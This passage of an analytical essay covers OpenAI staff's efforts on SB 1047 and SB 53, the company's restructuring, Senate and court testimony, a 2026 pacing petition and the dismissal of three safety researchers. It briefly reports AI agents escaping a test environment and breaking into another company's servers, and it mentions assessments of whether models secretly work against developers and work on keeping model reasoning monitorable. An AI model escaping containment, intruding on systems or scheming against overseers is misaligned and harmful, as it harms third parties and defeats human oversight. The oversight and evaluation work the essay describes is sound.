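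Only 37 of the 113 signatories, about a third, then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The signatories also included Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic. Olah risked much less than the OpenAI staff did, since his company had come to favor the bill.

This statement is better evidence about opinion inside the companies than the August letter, because its signatories included people who still worked there. At least fifteen OpenAI employees disagreed with the company's official position enough to sign a public statement. They were a small minority of its staff, and the count does not show how many of them worked on policy or had first raised the matter internally. OpenAI did not change its position before the governor decided.

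### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in the national security risks of AI. He therefore gave OpenAI the result it wanted but rejected its main argument. He may still have given weight to the companies' warnings about innovation, which his message also mentioned.

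The letters did not prevent the bill's veto, but they helped create a lasting group of expert supporters. In their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees: Saunders, the safety researcher Jeffrey Wu, and Cullen O'Keefe, who had led research on "policy frontiers" at the company.

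Newsom then appointed a working group on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith. The Right to Warn letter had made a very similar argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an April analysis of Wiener's next bill, used the same reasoning without citing the letter.

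Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of the law's disclosure rules or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The table compares the law with the four requests of June 2024.

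| Request in the Right to Warn letter | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks | Developers may not block or punish qualifying reports, but staff gain no general right to criticise |
| Anonymous access to the board, regulators and an independent body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates; staff may also go to the attorney general or a federal authority |
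| Freedom to raise concerns in public | None |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | None |

The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A policy researcher who studies regulation or the economic effects of AI might well fall outside this group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025) that late amendments removed contractors. Outside testers and auditors are therefore unprotected. Tech Policy Press criticised the limited range of people and disclosures covered and the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, which it expected to make lawsuits long and expensive.

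The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* had asked lawmakers to protect staff who go public when officials fail to act or the matter is urgent, and cited the right to warn as a precedent. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted less protection. They argued that existing law ties protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows what it covers, whereas researchers can honestly disagree about what is dangerous. This is a fair objection to a vague standard, but limiting protection to illegal acts would do nothing to close the gap that the letter complained of.

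It is hard to trace who narrowed the bill. The San Francisco Public Press found letters in the legislature's files in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but Wiener's office would not name the people involved in the late changes. OpenAI opposed the bill and again preferred a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported the bill.

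The Right to Warn letter deserves some credit for SB 53's whistleblower provisions, since it made the central argument for them a year earlier and lawmakers had quoted it. But the bill's sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes by the spring of 2025, so on that point the law partly codified their existing practice. As of January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI as publicly meeting the definition of a large developer and so having to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

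### OpenAI's restructuring

The letters of April 2025 concerned who controls OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm governed by the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. On 11 April twelve former employees, including Krueger, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Campbell and Ngo, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had used this structure to recruit staff. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was not going away.

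In an open letter later that month, *Not For Private Gain*, former employees, academics and nonprofit leaders asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the restructuring. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had said in June 2024 that special governance structures were not enough to restrain AI companies, but by signing the April brief they defended one. The two positions are compatible, since a weak safeguard can still be worth keeping if the alternative is none.

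On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. In October 2025 it completed a revised restructuring, under which the nonprofit appoints the new corporation's board and holds about a quarter of its shares. This is closer to what former staff asked for than anything that followed the letters on SB 1047. However, both attorneys general, who had the legal power to block the deal, had begun asking questions before April, and Musk and several charities were already fighting the plan. The former employees could contribute an account of what OpenAI had promised its recruits.

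## Court and Senate testimony, a staff petition and three dismissals

Witnesses have less choice about which questions to answer than people who write letters or resignation posts, and lying to Congress or a court is a crime. Two people who signed the April 2025 brief have also testified, Saunders to a US Senate subcommittee and Campbell to the jury in Musk's lawsuit. A staff petition and three dismissals in 2026 showed how OpenAI treated safety staff who still worked there.

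### Saunders at the Senate

Saunders testified on 17 September 2024, less than four weeks after he and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. But he said the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he thought it might therefore miss a dangerous ability in a future model. Brundage's account, a month later, is compatible with this, since staff could persuade the company to adopt tests, and even to publish the results, without being able to delay a launch until the tests were thorough. Saunders's charge is hard to check because his statement did not name a rushed launch.

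His complaint about security was more specific. He said that for long periods OpenAI had weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An engineer could know this first-hand, and OpenAI's own records would show whether it was true.

Saunders also said of his work on the Superalignment team that "we had to figure it out as we went along". He said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Leike had said much the same, as had Kahn's anonymous sources, but some of those sources may since have spoken publicly, so the number of separate witnesses is unclear.

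Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. He blamed incentives that affect the whole industry, and asked Congress for several things:

- a clear point of contact for people inside AI companies who want to report problems, and legal protection for those who do;
- compulsory testing by third parties before and after a model's release, with the results shared;
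- an independent oversight body and transparency requirements, along the lines that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

These measures would help employees inform outsiders and give outsiders more power to act on the information, but none would give employees more say in a company's decisions. That fits his reason for resigning, which was that he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

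### Campbell in Musk v. Altman

When Campbell left OpenAI, she told colleagues that she saw no place there to continue her work. On 7 May 2026 she testified in Oakland, where Musk's lawyers called her as a witness as they tried to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there. She had also worried that the board members who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Her testimony was harsher than her farewell message. She may have grown more critical, but Musk's side also had an interest in drawing out her complaints.

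Campbell's most concrete evidence concerned GPT-4. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported her testimony that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, released a version of the model in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Saunders and Kokotajlo had made the same claim in their August 2024 letter. The claim is more credible because Campbell repeated it under oath, in front of lawyers who could challenge her. But she is not fully independent of them, since all three had been colleagues and had signed the same brief.

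Campbell did not think this model was very risky, but she cared about the precedent. She wanted the company to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. The episode shows a limit on influence that resignation statements rarely mention. Even if staff persuade their company to set up a review board, a business partner may still launch the product without waiting for the board's review.

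Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her answer weakens Musk's claim to be the defender of safety more than it helps OpenAI, which could be safer than xAI and still break its own rules. The comparison is still useful to someone deciding where to work.

OpenAI's lawyers also asked her about the large amount of computing power AI development requires. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. If he is right, the products that Campbell thought were displacing research were also helping to pay for it. That would not resolve Leike's complaint about how OpenAI divided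 the computing power it already had.

On the same day as Campbell's evidence, the jury watched parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, a board member until November 2023. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. McCauley was not on the staff, but her evidence matters for people who, like Brundage, advised the board, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them will struggle to check whether he has followed an employee's advice.

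The Mendocino Voice also reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. The date is roughly right for AGI Readiness, her own team, but wrong for Superalignment, because Saunders had already told the Senate in September that the team "no longer exists". The reporter may have confused the two events, or Campbell may have misremembered.

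On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. OpenAI's victory therefore does not show that Campbell was wrong. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the suit. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

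### Pacing the Frontier

The best recent evidence that staff can influence a frontier company is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition with 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published that October after OpenAI dismissed them, reports that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Only 15 OpenAI employees had signed the statement in favour of SB 1047 two years earlier.

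The signatories argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Society might then need more time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they were not asking anyone to slow down immediately.

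OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the petition, whereas OpenAI's signatories had publicly contradicted their employer on SB 1047. The petition also spread the idea of "pacing" widely. Korbak and colleagues credit the term to Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

It is difficult to tell who influenced whom, however. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Staff may have persuaded these executives, or the executives' support may have made it safe for staff to sign. An employee who signs the same statement as the chief scientist is not taking the risk that the anonymous signatories of 2024 feared. Staff and executives may also have been reacting to OpenAI's disclosure that month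 that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The petition also requires very little of the companies. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on OpenAI, but the company could endorse the petition without postponing a release or spending money. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this. In a comment beside his signature, he said he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

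The request is modest for a good reason. If competition keeps companies from slowing down, asking one of them to do so alone does not solve the problem. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The petition is still weak evidence that staff can change what a company asks of lawmakers when the request would go against its interests. A bill that limited automated AI research would be a much better test, and OpenAI might find it more awkward to oppose one after endorsing the petition.

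### The dismissals of October 2026

About two months after the petition appeared, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

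A week later, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that, until their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent organisations. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, along with their responses, as stated in the letter and their posts on X.

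| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
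| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |

OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for saying so little about individual employees, but outsiders cannot judge the allegation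 without more detail.

The most important disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. If so, Korbak could have followed every existing rule and still angered his superiors. The written policies and the findings of OpenAI's investigation would do much to settle this.

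The two accounts agree on some points. Wang accepts that she opened a message not meant for her, but the two sides dispute whether it was an innocent mistake. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests that the work with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint, as Korbak says. The motive is still disputed. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, while a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

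The researchers also denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They had been working to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could spot dangerous intentions in it. Balesni was negotiating commitments on this with other companies and discussing them with OpenAI's executives and board members. He evidently had unusual access to senior people for a researcher, but he was still dismissed.

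The letter's praise for OpenAI's earlier openness deserves some weight, because people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their former employer. But the praise also supports their defence, since they did nothing wrong if frank contact with outsiders was normal.

### OpenAI's promise of access for outside evaluators

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep models monitorable, to protect open discussion and to honour Altman's 12 September promise that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. The research leader wrote in the memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

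OpenAI continued its work with METR. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo is to place six people at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

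These assessments are serious, but they don't give outsiders the access an employee has. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public report. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

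Contact with employees is also limited. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without these limits, an employee who has failed to persuade a manager might take the concern to an on-site assessor.

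OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such assessments, that it expected the relationships to deepen, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That judgement is fair as of the end of November 2026, but OpenAI may still keep the promise late, since it and Transluce intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. Anthropic had given METR employee-level access by mid-October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*), so greater access is clearly possible. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused OpenAI to offer less.

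### Comparison with the written statements

The testimony is consistent with the written statements about scarce resources and the growing importance of products. It also included points that a critic might leave out of a letter, such as Campbell's view that the GPT-4 release in India was not very dangerous in itself, and her favourable comparison with xAI.

The accounts conflict most clearly on how freely people at OpenAI could disagree. Korbak and colleagues wrote that an open culture had been a feature of the company "since its inception". That is hard to reconcile with the exit agreements OpenAI used until May 2024, or with the four then-current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. Wang had been an intern in 2019 and returned only in 2025, so she was not there during the disputes of 2024. Openness may have improved after OpenAI dropped the agreements. Achiam publicly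 criticized the subpoenas in October 2025 and kept a senior title for months afterward, which is consistent with an improvement.

The subject of the disagreement may also matter. Cunningham complained about limits on economic research in 2025, the same year Wang returned to OpenAI. Wang and her colleagues, who remember the company as open, worked on technical safety, where frank argument helps OpenAI find faults in its models. Economic research that reflects badly on AI does not help the company in this way, so its managers may have been less willing to tolerate it.
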